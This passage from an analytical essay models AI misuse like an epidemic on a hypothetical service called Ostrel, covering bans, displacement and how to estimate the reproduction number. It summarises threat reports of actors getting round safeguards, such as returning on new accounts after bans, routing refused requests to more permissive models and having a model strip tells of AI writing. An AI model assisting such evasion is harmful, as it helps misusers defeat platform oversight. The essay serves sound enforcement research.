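In a second case, nobody is immune, but an update prevents beginners from using the model for fraud. The update works perfectly for 54 of the 60 months, when R is zero, and fails completely for six consecutive months, when R is 2. The average R is again 0.2. In most months the only cases are the 20 seeds, but during the failure monthly cases grow to 60, 140, 300, 620, 1,260 and 2,540. The five-year total is 6,000, four times as many as with individual immunity. If the six months of failure had been scattered, the total would have been about 1,440, so how long a failure lasts matters more than how often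 one occurs.

Permissive settings on a large platform can lead to misuse within days. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people used Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, to generate about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. These figures count images, so there could be far fewer users. But the users needed no special skill, and all had access to the same feature.

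A working update also protects less than immunity in one respect. A person immune to measles remains immune in another country, but someone who can no longer use Ostrel's model for fraud still wants to commit fraud, and can download a model that will never receive the update.

### Quitting and coming back

In the simplest epidemic models, people who recover stop infecting others and can't catch the disease again. Fraudsters who quit keep their knowledge, and other people may still take up fraud through any guides they wrote. Fibich's version of the Bass model covers only part of this. Its adopters "recover" when they stop influencing others, even if they keep using the product.

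People who return can keep misuse going long after arrivals have stopped, much as dormant tuberculosis can become active years after infection. Suppose that each month 1 per cent of Ostrel's former fraudsters return and 4 per cent lose interest for good, so that one in five eventually comes back. At R = 0.6 and with 20 seeds a month, Ostrel would have 100 new cases a month instead of 50, counting each return as a new case. About 2,000 former fraudsters would remain who might return.

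If arrivals then stopped, Ostrel would still have about 42 new cases a month after one year and 32 a month after two. If no former fraudsters returned, the fraud would almost certainly end within a year. They may look like ordinary customers before they return, so a quiet month would not show that the fraud had ended. Ostrel could also mistake those who return for arrivals from outside, especially if they open new accounts after a ban.

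Quitting can also be contagious. Fibich describes people who leave a social network because their friends have left. If fraudsters likewise quit sooner when fewer of their friends are still involved, they have less time to recruit others, and R falls as the group shrinks. This would help misuse die out once it became rare.

### Effects on persistence

| Property of a disease's host | Counterpart among AI users | Effect on the result |
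|---|---|---|
| Catches the disease only through contact | Can start after reading the news or seeing an advertisement | Raises persistence, and a low R says little about the total |
| Does not want to be infected | Looks for the method, and can choose whether to teach it | Raises R while keen people remain, then lowers it as they run out |
| Belongs to a population that births replenish | Belongs to a pool that newcomers and easier tools replenish | Raises persistence, and can bring R back above 1 |
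| Can catch the disease from one infected person | May wait until several people recommend the misuse | Usually lowers the number of cases from isolated seeds, and no single R fits all seeds |
| Has individual immunity | Depends on the same model update as every other user | Lowers R while the update works, but a long failure can cause a large outbreak |
| May become immune after recovering | Keeps the knowledge and may return | Raises persistence, and delays the end after seeding stops |

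## How attackers differ from pathogens

Infected travelers bring measles into a country, and few choose their destination for its low vaccination rate, whereas fraudsters can compare services before they sign up. If Ostrel becomes stricter, some fraudsters may leave, some may return after a ban, and others may change how they work. The formula s/(1 − R) treats the seeding rate s as fixed, but both s and R can change when Ostrel changes its enforcement.

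Pathogens also adapt to control measures. Malaria parasites, for example, have become resistant to one drug after another. But this resistance arises from chance mutations, whereas attackers adapt on purpose and can do so quickly. Anthropic describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, that had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild any that was recognised.

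### When seeds respond to enforcement

Suppose 10 seeds a month reach Ostrel and R is 0.8. New cases then settle at 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 a month. If Ostrel cuts R to 0.5 and seeding stays the same, the level falls to 20. The table shows what happens if the crackdown also changes the seeding rate.

| Seeds a month after the crackdown | New cases a month at R = 0.5 | Change from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | −38 |
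| 10 | 20 | −30 |
| 15 | 30 | −20 |
| 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | +10 |

Ostrel loses its whole gain only if seeds rise from 10 to 25 a month. This break-even factor of 2.5 is (1 − new R)/(1 − old R), or 0.5/0.2. The factor is larger for a platform that starts close to the threshold. A cut in R from 0.95 to 0.8 helps unless seeds quadruple, but 29 per cent more seeds would cancel a cut from 0.3 to 0.1.

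One way a crackdown could bring Ostrel more arrivals is by moving recruiting out of its sight. Suppose Ostrel closes the accounts that circulate scam scripts, and fraudsters post the scripts on an outside forum instead. Each fraudster now recruits an average of 0.5 others in ways that Ostrel can see and 0.3 through the forum. The true R is still 0.8, so there are still 50 new cases a month. Ostrel would record 25 of them as recruits and 25 as arrivals, although only 10 are real seeds and the other 15 learned the method from Ostrel's own fraudsters. Ostrel would therefore see exactly the break-even figures if its crackdown had moved recruiting without preventing any.

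If only half of that recruiting moved to the forum and the rest stopped, R would be 0.65 and Ostrel would have 29 new cases a month. But the forum might reach more people than the closed accounts did. If each fraudster recruited 0.4 others through it, R would rise to 0.9 and the crackdown would double new cases to 100 a month.

Enforcement can also keep people away. If four of the ten attackers who seed Ostrel each month decide it isn't worth the trouble, the level falls to 12 cases a month instead of 20. If those four give up fraud, there are eight fewer cases a month overall. If they join a rival service where R is still 0.8, each starts a chain that averages five cases, so the rival gets 20 more cases a month while Ostrel has eight fewer. If R is 0.5 on both services, the move doesn't change the total.

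Bans lower R by shortening the time in which a fraudster can recruit. Someone who recruits 0.1 others a week for eight weeks has an R of 0.8, and a permanent ban after four weeks would cut that to 0.4. If the same person returns a week later and stays for the remaining three weeks, R is 0.7.

### Returning after a ban

AI companies have reported several cases of banned users returning quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One project aimed to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, although Anthropic does not assert that the researchers intended harm. The platform's operator regained access within days. Even before the ban, the platform passed requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and the developer later changed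 the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude's refusals, rather than the ban, seem to have caused this partial move to other providers.

Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scam centres very often try to start again after a disruption, with some changes to their behaviour.

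A company that counted accounts would mistake such returns for new seeds. For example, one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated political news, and such a company would count 29 seeds instead of one.

### Moving between models

Some actors banned by one company turn up at another. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z", and it later linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025. In another case, OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on its own service, and Anthropic then found a network of fake grassroots comments in Kenya. Without such exchanges, each company might have recorded the same actor as a new seed.

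Other attackers use several models at once. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people. In two weeks of April 2026, about 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a smaller model from another company suggested replies to paid workers, and a third model produced images. The workers made the live video calls that the AI could not. If one provider banned the studio, it would still have the workers and the other models, and would need to replace only that provider's model.

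AI may also be a fairly small part of an operation. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that threat actors typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Posts from the same AI-generated batch could receive tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on how popular the posting account was. In one scam, targeted advertisements seemed to be a key source of victims. Losing access to a chat model might make such operations slower or clumsier without ending them.

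In the clearest example, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, which kept this case of misuse off OpenAI's service. But the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports described a wider programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers.

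### Changing methods, and sometimes stopping

Operators also follow public discussion of how people recognise AI-generated text. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that one scam network had asked ChatGPT to leave out a punctuation mark that many people online took as a sign of AI writing. Detection that relies on a single sign may therefore work less well once people start to discuss that sign. If Ostrel used such a sign to count fraudsters, its count could fall even if none had left.

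Publicity may also discourage a particular use of AI without ending the operation behind it. "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024, had used an unusual number of AI-generated images, but when it returned, it generated far fewer of them with ChatGPT. The French government agency VIGINUM also observed that the operation's use of such images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and the social media company Meta had published their reports. But the operators started to make more short videos, and in some cases had ChatGPT write prompts for what was apparently another company's video generator.

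Some operators at a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online fraud. They were evidently aware of the risk of punishment, but we can't tell from the question whether that risk changed what they did.

### Cases that companies cannot see

These reports cover only what the companies detected. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse on its service. Persistent, well-organised groups may be overrepresented because they give investigators more to find. A fraudster who quits after a first ban gives the companies nothing further to report, so the reports probably make bans look less effective than they are. The reports also leave out anyone who moved to a downloaded model and never came back, which makes bans look more effective.

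Suppose Ostrel bans 40 fraudsters and recognises 10 when they return. The other 30 may have given up, moved to a rival service, switched to a model on their own computers or returned unnoticed. Ostrel's caseload would look the same whichever they did, but victims would benefit only if the fraudsters gave up.

Investigators who see the results of an attack can sometimes find misuse that account records would miss. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. The investigators had high confidence, based on the style of the code, that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, but they did not believe it was Google's own model, Gemini. This is evidence of misuse outside Google's service, but it doesn't show whether the criminals had tried Gemini first, used a rival company's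 model or run a model themselves.

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that by the following year threat actors would run their models locally and the companies would lose sight of them altogether. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still finding many of them on their services. The prediction may still be right about many others, because the companies' records could not show them leaving.

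### How often enforcement moves crime elsewhere

Researchers have studied displacement for much longer in other kinds of crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or target. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of these observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell beyond what the measure had targeted. In the thirteen studies that allowed overall effects to be compared, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

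If AI misuse behaved similarly, Ostrel's break-even case would be unusual. But a burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets, while a fraudster can switch to another chatbot in minutes, so displacement could well be more common among online services.

Attacks for hire are a closer comparison. "Booter" services charge a small fee to flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it fails. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of attack records to test whether attacks fell after police action. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. When a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined closures with arrests reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks.

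These figures already account for customers who switched to another booter, because their attacks would still have appeared in the records. Closing a market or many services at once worked better than closing one, which suggests that a ban by Ostrel alone would do less than simultaneous bans by several providers. But the reductions might be smaller for AI, because booter customers had nothing like an open-weight model that they could keep after the seller was gone.

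Online communities can also move together. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One consisted of Donald Trump supporters and the other of men who called themselves involuntarily celibate. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their new sites than on Reddit. Fewer newcomers would mean a lower R if those communities were spreading a misuse of AI.

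The Trump supporters' community also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. Enforcement could similarly leave Ostrel's rivals with fewer but more committed fraudsters, and any who later came to Ostrel might recruit more people than an ordinary seed. Two communities are too few to show how common this is. The study also measured activity on the communities' new sites, so it would have missed members who went elsewhere.

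### A forecast about simple models

If enforcement drives attackers away from closed services, freely available models should eventually account for most misuse. Johnson, Sear and Illari (2023) predicted in *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* that most misuse would involve simple, freely available models such as GPT-2, an early and much weaker relative of the models behind ChatGPT.

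They had four reasons. Anyone could run such a model continuously on a laptop or even a phone. It could already imitate posts from online communities so well that they thought readers would struggle to tell real posts from generated ones. More advanced models had a filter that overrode answers to contentious prompts. And negative wording could make the simple model's answers more inflammatory.

Johnson and colleagues also predicted when such activity would become common. They used a pattern found in insurgencies and cyberattacks, in which the time between successive attacks shrinks as the attackers gain experience:

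τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−β)

Here τ₁ is the first interval, τₙ is the nth, and β determines how quickly the intervals shrink. If τ₁ were 100 days and β were 1, the tenth interval would be ten days and the hundredth would be one day. The researchers had no records of AI attacks to fit, so they used values from earlier cyberattacks. They noted that a first interval of about 100 days also roughly matched the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar models. From these values, they estimated that attacks would occur almost daily by early 2024.

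Nobody appears to have kept the records needed to check the date. Some operations were certainly at least daily within a few years. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 20 a day since the agency registered the sites in mid-2025. Most of them attracted little attention.

The prediction about simple models looks weaker, because the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic describe used recent commercial models despite the filters. OpenAI's models refused clearly malicious requests, but much of what the operators wanted, such as translation or ordinary code, looked harmless on its own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. China has plenty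 of open-weight models, but OpenAI could not determine why the operators had chosen an American service.

The evidence comes from companies that can watch only their own closed models, so it doesn't establish that closed models dominate. The Chinese programme that targeted Japan's prime minister relied on locally run models, and open-weight generators produced most of the sexual videos in the samples Kamachee and colleagues examined. Today's open models are also far more capable than GPT-2. Johnson and colleagues were probably right that free models would matter a great deal, but attackers have had little reason to settle for simple ones.

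Their paper also includes a mathematical model of enforcement. It represents moderators and malicious communities as two populations whose members keep joining into clusters and splitting apart. When a cluster of moderators finds a malicious cluster, the stronger one usually wins. If the moderators' total strength is A and the malicious communities' is B, and A is larger, the time needed to remove every malicious community is

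T = 2B + ½(A − B) × ln(B(A − B)/A).

Suppose the two strengths add up to 1,000. If the moderators have 600, removal takes about 1,290 units of time. If they have 800, it takes about 1,900, even though there are half as many communities to remove. At 990, it falls to about 1,140. Stronger moderation can take longer because the remaining communities form smaller clusters, which are harder to notice.

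For Ostrel, this would mean the last few fraudsters could take longer to find than the first few hundred. But the malicious communities in the model don't choose a platform for its lax enforcement, and nobody replaces the ones that moderators remove. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that future AI might predict how clusters form and help malicious groups avoid containment.

### Attackers who need the strongest models

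Romance fraudsters lose little by leaving Ostrel for an open model, but attackers who depend on the newest capabilities have fewer alternatives. If every closed service blocks them, they have to use a weaker model or wait several months for open models to catch up.

A researcher who was planning to adapt a bird flu virus to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's stronger models had filters that blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study planning. The safeguards did not make the researcher stop, but they limited what the researcher gained. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, however, and could not see whether the researcher also used another company's model.

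Some attackers go to great lengths to get better models than the free ones. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach it failed, although the group did steal customers' access to models that were already available. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports that threat actors seek anonymous access to premium models on a large scale. They would have little reason to do so if free models were good enough for them.

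But the lag between closed and open models offers no protection if another closed service is more permissive. Anthropic reports that employees of Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train their own. After its safeguards made the attempt less productive, they switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. How much an attacker loses by leaving a strict service therefore depends on the best model that will still do the work, whether open or closed.

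Even when all the closed services are equally strict, the lag before open models catch up mostly delays misuse. Suppose ten people a month want to use a capability that open models will not have for six months, and a tenth of those waiting lose interest each month. About 42 of the 60 would still be waiting when the open model arrived. They might all begin at about the same time, on their own computers, where Ostrel could not see them. The delay would directly prevent only 18 cases, but it would give potential victims six months to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws the capability could exploit.

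## How the reproduction number of misuse could be measured

All of Ostrel's values of R so far are inventions. A company that wanted to measure its real R could start from the share of its cases that are seeds. When the caseload has settled at s/(1 − R), this share equals 1 − R, so

R = 1 − seeds/all cases.

If 40 of 100 cases are seeds, R is 0.6.

*Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues, 2013) applied this to animal viruses that sometimes infect people, treating infections from animals as the seeds. It showed that the formula works even if officials find only a small fraction of cases, as long as they are equally likely to find seeds and other cases. If Ostrel caught a tenth of each, it would have 4 seeds and 6 recruits, and the estimate would still be 0.6. But if it watched new accounts closely and caught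 half of the seeds and only a quarter of the recruits, it would have 20 seeds and 15 recruits, and R would appear to be 0.43.

The formula can't give a value above 1, because the seeds' share of cases can't be negative. Suppose R on Ostrel is really 1.2, and 20 seeds a month start to arrive when it has no fraudsters. After a year there would have been about 3,550 cases, including 240 seeds. The formula gives 0.93, although the fraud is growing by more than 20 per cent a month. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) avoids this by dividing the number of recruits by the number of people who have had time to recruit. On Ostrel, about 3,310 recruits divided by the 2,758 fraudsters of the first 11 months gives 1.2.

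### Seeds that nobody recognises

A more likely mistake is to count seeds as recruits. If 80 of the 100 cases were seeds and Ostrel recognised only 40 of them, it would measure R as 0.6 when the true value was 0.2. The fraud would look closer to sustaining itself than it was, and Ostrel might put too much effort into stopping recruitment, expecting to prevent 60 cases when it could prevent only 20. A company with a steady caseload and no record of where its fraudsters came from would count every case as a recruit and always get an R of 1.

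Measles officials have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimates R at 0.79 from 157 known imports among 759 cases, but 29 of the 153 outbreaks had an unknown source. If each of those 29 had begun with an unrecognised import, R would be 0.75. By the study's formula, a country with poor surveillance of imports would overestimate R, although the study warns that it would underestimate it.

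Assumptions about seeds matter more in a study of *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite that can lie dormant in the liver and cause relapses. In *Using observed incidence to calibrate the transmission level of a mathematical model*, Champagne, Gerhards and colleagues (2022) calculated the R that would produce a given steady number of cases, under 10,000 combinations of assumptions about treatment, reporting and the parasite's biology. When they assumed no imports, R came out just above 1, because malaria could not otherwise persist in their model. When they assumed that imports made up 10 per cent of the same number of cases, most values were close to 0.7, but they varied widely and some were still above 1.

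If 10 per cent of cases are imported, the simple formula gives an R of 0.9. Relapses probably explain the difference, since they made up about 60 per cent of new cases in the model. A relapse is a new case of illness but not a new infection. If 60 of 100 cases are relapses, only 40 are new infections, and if 10 of those 40 are imported, the formula gives an R of 0.75.

Fraudsters who quit and come back could mislead Ostrel in a similar way. In the earlier example with 100 new cases a month, 20 were seeds, 20 were returns and 60 were recruits. If Ostrel counted the returning fraudsters as recruits, it would estimate R as 0.8, although each case led to only 0.6 recruits on average.

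### Seeds that spread more or less than other cases

Even if Ostrel identified every seed, the formula would be wrong if seeds recruited more or fewer people than other fraudsters did. Creswell, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases*, examined this for COVID-19. They let each imported case infect ε times as many people as a local case, so that R describes local cases only. For Ostrel's 40 seeds and 60 recruits, the equivalent formula is

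R = 60/(60 + 40ε).

If seeds and recruits bring in the same number of people on average, ε is 1 and R is 0.6. If seeds bring in a fifth as many people as recruits do, R is 0.88, because the recruited fraudsters must have done more of the recruiting. If seeds bring in twice as many, R is 0.43.

Hong Kong had good enough records to estimate ε. An earlier reconstruction of who infected whom there gave an average of 0.74 infections per imported case and 3.68 per local case, so ε, the ratio of the two, was about 0.2. Creswell and colleagues used this value for the period from 23 January to 24 March 2020. For 20.8 per cent of that time, they estimated that R was above 1, while the usual method, which assumes ε is 1, gave an estimate below 1. Officials who relied on the usual method could have believed the outbreak was under control when it wasn't. In the Chinese province of Hainan, where ε was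 about 0.79, using that value instead of 1 made little difference.

*EpiRegress*, a study of New South Wales, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, estimated that each imported COVID-19 case directly caused 0.02 to 0.10 local cases on average. When imports were a large share of cases, two standard methods estimated R to be below 1 if they assumed that imported cases spread the virus as much as local ones, and above 1 if they excluded imported cases.

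Imported cases can also spread more than local ones. Routledge, Romero Chevéz and colleagues (2018) found this in El Salvador, in *Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting*. El Salvador had 91 confirmed malaria cases between 2010 and early 2016 and classified 30 of them as imported, so the simple formula gives about 0.67. The researchers instead used the dates of symptoms to estimate how likely each patient was to have infected each later one, and got an average of 0.61. They adapted their method from research on how information spreads, so it might also work for fraudsters if Ostrel knew when each one started.

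Travellers with COVID-19 often had to quarantine, which kept ε low. For fraud, ε could be above 1 because seeds bring experience, or below 1 because they know fewer people on Ostrel.

### What outbreak sizes add

Sometimes investigators can tell which cases belong together without knowing which came first. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, explain that the total number of cases can't reveal R below the threshold, because it doesn't show how many were seeds. But every chain starts with exactly one seed, so the average size of a chain is enough:

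R = 1 − 1/average size.

If Ostrel's chains contained 2.5 fraudsters on average, R would be 0.6.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith tested this on monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, where teams had investigated 209 cases in 125 clusters between 1980 and 1984. Some clusters contained several people who had caught the virus from animals, so there were 147 chains of infection. That number of chains gives an R of 0.30, the same as their estimate from detailed contact tracing. If they had treated each cluster as one chain, R would have been 0.40. Ostrel could make this mistake if three members of a criminal forum signed up separately in the same week and it assumed that one had recruited the others.

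Investigations can also distort the measured sizes of clusters. Suppose R is 0.7 and officials notice only 1 per cent of cases, but find everyone else in a cluster once they have noticed one. They are more likely to find large clusters, because these contain more cases to notice. Cauchemez and colleagues calculate that the clusters officials find would contain 18.3 cases on average, compared with 3.3 for all clusters. Estimating R from the average size of the found clusters would give about 0.95 instead of 0.7.

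They use only the first case that officials find in each cluster and ask whether it was a seed. When officials detect few cases, R is roughly 1 minus the share of these first-found cases that were seeds. For one new variant of swine flu in the United States, pigs had infected three of the six first-found patients, so R was about 0.5. For the other variants, pigs had infected 17 of 21, so R was about 0.2. With only six clusters, the plausible range for the new variant was wide, from 0.2 to at least 0.8.

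AI companies also tend to find more accounts after they find the first, so Ostrel could use the same method. If investigators missed cases at random and never followed up, chains would look shorter than they were, and R would seem too low rather than too high.

### Counts that hover and swing

Without information about seeds or chains, Ostrel might compare one month's new cases with the next month's. But when the caseload is steady, this ratio is 1 whatever R is. *Critical fluctuations in epidemic models explain COVID-19 post-lockdown dynamics* (Aguiar, Bidaurrazaga Van-Dierdonck and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simulated epidemic among two million people, in which R was fixed at 0.9 and there was a small flow of imported infections. The reproduction number calculated from the resulting cases hovered around 1, sometimes above it.

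They argue that this explains what happened in Spain's Basque Country after its lockdown ended in the summer of 2020. Hospital admissions rose slightly and then fluctuated around a constant level from August until the end of October. The model fits those months well, but people who became more careful whenever cases rose could also have produced a plateau.

Counts fluctuate more near the threshold because chains vary more in size. If the number of recruits per fraudster follows a Poisson distribution, the average chain at R = 0.6 has 2.5 cases, with a standard deviation of about 3. At R = 0.95 the average is 20 and the standard deviation is about 87. Suppose two platforms average 20 new cases a month. One has eight seeds a month and an R of 0.6, so its monthly count has a standard deviation of about 6. The other has one seed a month and an R of 0.95, so its standard deviation is about 14.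 The second platform's count could fall close to zero or rise above 45 without any change in R.

Large swings can also come from outside the platform. In the earlier example of an open-weight release, Ostrel's new cases rose from 50 to 110 and then 116 a month, while R stayed at 0.6. If Ostrel assumed the usual 20 seeds had arrived each month, it would estimate R as 1.8 in the first month and 0.87 in the second.

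Researchers who study financial markets have the same difficulty. They often use models in which each trade makes further trades more likely for a while, and the average number of trades that one trade triggers corresponds to R. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) shows that these models overestimate this number if they treat outside influences as changing more smoothly than they do. In that study, the model had to allow for changes over a few tens of minutes or less, and allowing for changes over two hours wasn't enough.

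Brief changes in R can also distort estimates of it. Sornette simulated processes in which R was 0.65 except during one episode, when it was 1.35. A standard model that assumed a constant R gave a median estimate of 0.96, although the average over time was 0.79. Someone relying on that estimate might think R was always close to the threshold, when it was well below the threshold most of the time and clearly above it during the episode.

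Sornette's alternative is to fit two models, one in which R rises and one in which arrivals surge, and see which fits the data better. In simulations where arrivals surged and R did not change, this method wrongly found a rise in R less than 1 per cent of the time. But it can fail if the assumed time between a case and the cases it causes is wrong, so Ostrel would need to know how long recruiting usually takes.

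### Reproduction numbers for AI agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues based their estimates on posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They collected 370,737 posts from its first 12 days, about half of the total, and searched them for keywords referring to 47 capabilities. They classed 29 capabilities as benign (such as programming in Python), 11 as dual-use (such as trading), and seven as risky (such as software exploits).

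In their model, a Moltbook community becomes active when an agent there mentions a capability, and inactive when the discussion stops. Active communities can activate others. If such a process sustains itself without seeds, the share of active communities, f, settles at 1 − 1/R. Rearranging this gives their formula, R = 1/(1 − f).

The estimate is based on all agents that had ever mentioned the capability rather than active communities. For dual-use capabilities, this was 71.7 per cent of agents, which gives a reproduction number of 3.53. The number is 2.33 for benign capabilities and 1.26 for risky ones.

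The formula would give similar results even if no agent had influenced another. In the earlier example of customers who took up romance fraud after reading about it in the press, 2,100 of 10,000 had started by the end of a year. R was zero, but the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.21), or 1.27, almost the same as the value for risky capabilities.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether the timing of mentions suggested spread by shuffling the dates 1,000 times and comparing the results with the real sequence. Mentions of benign and dual-use capabilities showed patterns that were unlikely to arise by chance, but outside events that prompted many agents to post about the same thing could also have produced them. Mentions of risky capabilities, the category most relevant to misuse, showed no sign of spread (p = 0.993).

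They also found that mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. This is weak evidence of spread, because the data begin on the day Moltbook launched, and mentions of almost anything would have grown as agents joined.

Their conclusion that the spread resists suppression seems to result from a calculation error. They state that reducing transmission by some percentage reduces R by the same percentage, so a 30 per cent reduction should lower R to 2.47 for dual-use capabilities and to 0.88, below the threshold of 1, for risky ones. But they report 2.01 for dual-use capabilities and find that no category falls below 1 even after a 70 per cent reduction with faster recovery. Their figures match those obtained by reducing f instead and recalculating R as 1/(1 − f), which never falls below 1.

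Other reproduction numbers for AI describe processes other than human misuse. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how attacks spread among simulated AI agents, with no human misusers. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) gives a value of 2.62 for how AI-generated material contaminates training data, but describes it as the output of a scenario rather than a measurement.

### Imitation and shared interests

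Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that agents on Moltbook may have mentioned the same capabilities because their owners gave them similar instructions. People resemble their friends for reasons other than imitation, too. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) use the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, but they may also have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing.

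Suppose that 1,000 of Ostrel's 10,000 customers belong to a fraud forum and mostly know one another. On their own initiative, 10% of them take up romance fraud, compared with 0.1% of the other customers. Customers who know a fraudster would then be far more likely to become one, even though nobody recruited them.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't generally show whether one friend influenced another or both acted on a shared trait, when that trait is hidden. If Joey jumps off a bridge, he probably loves thrills. Since people tend to befriend others like themselves, his friend Ian probably does too, so Joey's jump helps to predict Ian's even if it had no influence on him. Knowing who jumped first, or whether Ian had jumped before, doesn't solve this. Researchers would have to record either the traits that make people jump or the traits that make them friends. One study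 of an online service matched users on 46 characteristics, but a hidden one could still have accounted for some of the apparent influence.

Shared surroundings cause similar problems. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people who know each other often encounter the same outside influences. For example, two Ostrel customers in the same chat group might see the same advertisement for a scam bot.

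Researchers can estimate how much information spreads between users and how much comes from outside sources if they accept stronger assumptions. *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks* (2012) used a month of complete Twitter data and looked for information that appeared to jump across the network. The study attributed 71 per cent of the volume of information to spread between users and 29 per cent to outside sources. That split depends on the study's model, because someone whose contacts had posted a story might still have learned it from television.

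Another approach is to intervene, since stopping Joey makes Ian less likely to jump if Joey influences him, but not if they merely share a love of thrills. Suppose Ostrel has a backlog of suspected fraudsters that will take its investigators a month to clear. It could handle them in random order and compare how many contacts of the suspects it handles first and last take up fraud during that month. The random order should make the two groups similar on average, even in traits that Ostrel can't see, so a difference would be good evidence of recruitment. Delaying bans for such a test would expose more victims to fraud, so the test makes sense only where a backlog already exists.

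### What a platform would have to record

Iran's measles records include each patient's travel history, source of exposure and the date the rash appeared, but the information about contacts is incomplete. The table shows what Ostrel would need for a comparable estimate.

| Information | Measles equivalent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| How each fraudster learned the method | Travel history and source of exposure | Seeds look like recruits, and R seems too high |
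| Which accounts belong to the same person, and who had contact with whom | Contacts with other patients | One person looks like several cases, or separate chains look like one |
| When each person first used the model for fraud | Date of rash | Ostrel can't tell who could have recruited whom |
| How many seeds and recruits it fails to detect | Unreported cases | R seems too high or too low, depending on which it misses more often |

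The first item is the hardest to obtain, since fraudsters have little reason to explain where they learned the method. Epidemiologists often rely on simple rules instead. Iran counted a measles case as imported if the patient was exposed abroad 7 to 21 days before the rash. Ostrel could count someone as a seed if they used a finished scam script in their first week on the service. This rule would wrongly include people who learned from an Ostrel customer before signing up, and miss existing customers who found a script on an outside forum.

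Ostrel could estimate how many cases it misses by comparing two ways of finding fraudsters. Suppose its automatic filters find 60 fraudsters, reports from victims lead to 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The filters then find 30 of the 50 known from reports, or 60 per cent. If the two methods work independently, the filters probably find about 60 per cent of all fraudsters, which means there are about 100 in total. Doing this separately for seeds and recruits would show whether Ostrel is more likely to miss one group than the other.

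Some origins will remain unknown, so Ostrel could give R as a range. If 40 of its 100 cases are known seeds, 25 are known recruits and 35 could be either, R lies between 0.25 and 0.6, provided the other assumptions hold. Tracing 20 of those 35 would narrow the range from 0.35 wide to 0.15. Adding another 100 cases with the same mix of known and unknown origins would not narrow it.

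## Whether reducing transfer on one platform is enough

Suppose Ostrel traces its cases well enough to be confident that its R is 0.6. Its managers might then reason as follows:

1. Ostrel can bring R below 1.
2. When R is below 1, every chain of recruitment eventually ends.
3. Romance fraud on Ostrel will therefore end.

### Where the argument fails

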